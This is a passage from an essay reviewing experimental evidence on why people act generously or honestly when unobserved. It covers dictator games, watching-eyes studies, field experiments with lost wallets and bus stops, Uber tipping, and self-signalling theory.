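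Buchanan also describes experiments in which Nicholas Bardsley and John List separately let dictators take money from the other player as well as give it. Gifts fell significantly. This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the preference account. If Ann would rather give $2 than nothing, she should still want to give $2 when she is also allowed to take $5. People seem to judge what a decent person would do partly by the available options, and to consider giving nothing decent enough when they could have taken money.

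### Pictures of eyes

In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported that dictators gave more when drawings of eyes were in view, even though the drawings added no observer. Nettle and colleagues (2013), in *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, thought the finding important because the images were crude and contradicted what the players had been told about their anonymity. It suggested that the mind has an automatic mechanism for detecting a gaze, which can affect generosity whatever a person believes.

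Later studies have mostly failed to show that images of eyes make people more generous. When Nettle and colleagues combined seven dictator-game studies, eyes did not raise the average gift, though more people gave something. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017), reported two larger meta-analyses and found no increase in either the average gift or the share of people who gave. The first combined 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to the British Psychological Society.

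The most recent test, *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), took place online in China. Pairs of people divided 10 yuan while looking at either the Eye of Horus, an ancient Egyptian symbol, or a cloud. Proposers offered 5.56 yuan on average under the eye and 5.52 under the cloud in the first study (260 people), and 5.19 and 5.23 in the second (256 people). In the second study, 75% of proposers offered an exactly equal split under the eye, compared with 89% under the cloud, the reverse of what the theory predicts. But proposers already offered half or more on average, which left little room for the eye to increase their offers. They also had a selfish reason to be fair, since their partner could reject the offer.

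Daniel Nettle defends a narrower claim in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022). Nettle accepts that the effect is more fragile and fleeting in economic games than it first seemed, but thinks it may be real in other settings, and that further laboratory replications cannot settle the matter. In an earlier study by Nettle's research group, people using an honesty box in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in weeks when a picture of eyes hung above it as in weeks with a picture of flowers. The meta-analysis by Northover and colleagues did not include that study. The 2019 meta-analysis *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* gives Nettle some support. It combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%.

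The chance of being seen may explain part of why pictures of eyes affect honesty boxes more than anonymous online dictator games. A colleague can walk into a coffee room at any moment, so a picture of eyes there may remind people of a real risk, and even calculating people might respond to it. An anonymous online game has no such risk. Cheating an honesty box also breaks a rule that everyone knows, while there is no set rule for how much a dictator should give.

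Another possible explanation is that people who see images of eyes in a laboratory guess what the researcher hopes to find. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behaviour among anonymous strangers*, and found no effect of such cues on altruism in the field. In Bradley and colleagues' meta-analysis, real onlookers changed people's behaviour more than cues of being watched did.

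This evidence gives little support to the idea that feeling watched makes anonymous people generous. It is a smaller problem for the mismatch account as a whole. People walk past faces on posters all day, so they may ignore a drawing even if they are slow to believe that no one is watching them.

### People who did not know they were in a study

Subjects in a double-blind experiment still know that somebody will read the results. To remove this audience too, researchers have to study people who don't know they are in an experiment.

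Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas with people who did not know they were in an experiment. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes the set-up. One actor stood near a person waiting alone and talked on the phone. A second actor told the person that he was late for a ride to the airport and offered them $20 in unspent casino chips, which they could share with the stranger on the phone. *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* notes that almost two thirds of people share something in laboratory dictator games. At the bus stops, nobody did. The study's abstract, printed by Decision Science News, concludes that experiments may greatly exaggerate how generous people are in ordinary life.

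The result fits calculated reputation, but the test is peculiar because the stranger was standing a few feet away and might have seen what happened. The study removed the researcher as an observer, along with the researcher's implied question about how much to share. People rarely split a lucky find with whoever is nearby, and a person with a real concern for fairness might not think it applies there. Keeping a gift also takes nothing from anyone, unlike keeping a lost wallet.

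In *From the lab to the field* (2012), Jan Stoop got the opposite result with envelopes of money. His dictators also did not know that they were in an experiment, and they behaved very generously. Not knowing they are being studied therefore does not by itself make people selfish.

Sports-card dealers are a better test of reputation because they differ in how much a good reputation is worth to them. In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, List (2006) had dealers and their customers play a gift-exchange game. The buyer offers a price, and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods. List notes that this is in effect a prisoner's dilemma played in turns, since a seller who has been paid gains by handing over worse goods. Dealers who knew they were in an experiment rewarded generous offers with better quality, as students do. Harford (2009), in *How an inconvenient economist upset the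 cool crowd*, reports that dealers who did not know behaved far more selfishly.

In the market itself, dealers who expected to trade with a buyer again supplied better quality, but only when the buyer could have an independent certifier check it. Calculated reputation predicts this, as do models of indirect reciprocity when the chance of anyone learning the truth is close to zero. The finding is also evidence against a general habit of fair dealing, because dealers with regular customers did not extend their good conduct to sales that nobody could check. It may not apply far beyond card dealers, who bargain for a living and whose buyers at card fairs expect them to look after their own interests.

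The lost-wallet study points the other way. The employees also did not know that they were in a study. Colleagues and bystanders could still observe them, but fear of detection does not explain why they were more likely to return wallets with more money. The public and academic economists both expected people to keep the larger sums, according to the University of Zurich, yet employees returned wallets with money more often than empty ones in 38 of the 40 countries.

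Some features of the study may have encouraged honesty. Ethics Unwrapped suggests that employees copied the person at the counter, who had apparently decided not to keep the wallet. It contrasts this with a study that the psychologists Merritt and Fowler reported in 1948, in which people were alone when they found stamped letters dropped on pavements. Finders posted 85% of the ordinary letters but only 54% of those that seemed to contain a coin. Smithsonian Magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets* lists police stations and courts among the places that received wallets, and people who work there have more to fear from an accusation of theft. But the copying and the fear would have been the same for empty and full wallets, so they don't explain why money raised the rate. The study is therefore better evidence for preference, or for a wish not to be a thief, than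 for reputation.

Passengers who book a ride by app decide whether to tip after getting out, when neither the driver nor any companion is watching, though the company has a record. *The Drivers of Social Preferences* (Chandar, Gneezy and colleagues, 2019) examined UberX rides over four weeks in August and September 2017, according to UChicago News' *Nearly two-thirds of Uber riders never tip, study finds*. It found that passengers tipped on more than 15% of trips. Nearly 60% of people never tipped, and only 1% always did.

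If the people who sometimes tip travel about as often as other passengers, they tip on a little over a third of their trips. A fixed habit would produce more people who always tip, and a steady preference for rewarding drivers probably would too. A calculated concern for reputation doesn't explain why anybody tips. Passengers seem to respond to something about the particular trip, and Chandar and colleagues found that differences between passengers and their circumstances explained far more of the variation in tipping than differences between drivers did.

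### Oneself as the audience

Someone alone with a till may leave the money there to keep a good opinion of themselves. The University of Zurich quotes Alain Cohn as saying that people value their self-image as honest more than a short-term gain. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a theory of self-signalling on this idea. In their account, people are unsure of their deeper motives, and later remember what they did better than why they did it. They therefore judge themselves by their conduct, much as an outsider would, which gives them a reason to behave well when alone.

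Suppose Ann finds $30 and thinks there is a 60% chance that she is an honest person. Honest people always return money, and 40% of other people do too, for reasons such as fear. If she returns it, she can raise her estimate to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 79%. If she keeps it, she knows that she is not honest. Suppose also that being certain of her honesty would be worth $50 to her, and that a partial belief is worth the corresponding fraction. Returning the money then gives her a self-image worth about $39, which is more than the $30 she would have by keeping it, so she returns it.

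By the same arithmetic, Ann would keep $60. The self-image theory can explain why people returned fuller wallets more often only if the damage to self-image grows faster than the sum. This is plausible, since the people Cohn and colleagues surveyed said keeping more money would feel more like stealing. But it is an extra assumption, and without a separate measure of self-image the theory can fit almost any result.

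The theory also predicts that Ann may deceive herself by not asking whether anybody lost the money. This is easier to test, because an outside observer can see whether she looked for the owner. Suppose she could keep the $30 without finding out. If her belief in her honesty stayed at 60%, she would have $30 in cash and a self-image worth another $30, which is better than either of the other results. Not asking is itself some evidence of dishonesty, so her belief should fall somewhat, but she still does best by not asking as long as it stays above about 19%.

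Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this kind of avoidance in 2007. In the first version, dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for their partner, and $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, other dictators also chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but did not know whether the $6 option gave their partner $1 and the $5 option gave $5, or the other way round. Both were equally likely, and dictators could click a button to find out for free. Nearly half did not click. Among those whose actual payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the equal split.

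People who wanted their partner to do well would have clicked to see how their choice affected that partner. People who cared only about their own money had no reason to click, but the first version suggests that they were a minority. The two groups compared had only 19 and 16 people, but later experiments have found the same pattern. When Linh Vu and colleagues combined experiments of this kind in 2023, 40% of participants avoided the information, and people behaved altruistically about 16 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when they had it from the start.

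There are other possible reasons besides self-image. Some people may not have bothered to click, and others may have wanted ignorance as an excuse to offer the researcher, since the computer recorded whether they clicked. An earlier experiment by Dana and others shows that people can care what others think of them even when the players are anonymous. Dictators with $10 could take $9 and leave, and the recipient would never hear of the game. About a third did so, although they could have kept $10 by staying, or kept $9 and given $1 away. Hardly anyone left when the recipient was not going to learn about the game.

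This result is hard to reconcile with Koch and Normann's finding that it made no difference whether recipients knew about the game. One possible reason is that their dictators were already hidden from the researcher. Another is that leaving lets people avoid giving when they feel obliged to give but would rather not, and Koch and Normann's dictators could not leave. The review *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (2026) describes how results like these led some experimenters to doubt that dictator games measure pure altruism, or are suitable for studying prosocial behaviour at all.

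Concern for self-image may itself come from reputation, as Hume suggested. A child whom adults praise for honesty may learn to want the praise and then to praise herself. The experiments on avoidance do not test this, but they do suggest that people judge themselves leniently when they have managed to avoid relevant information.

This may partly explain why the field studies disagree. The lost wallets showed the owner's name, so an employee who kept one could hardly pretend that nobody would miss it. The people at the Las Vegas bus stop knew nothing about the stranger on the telephone and did not have to find out anything.
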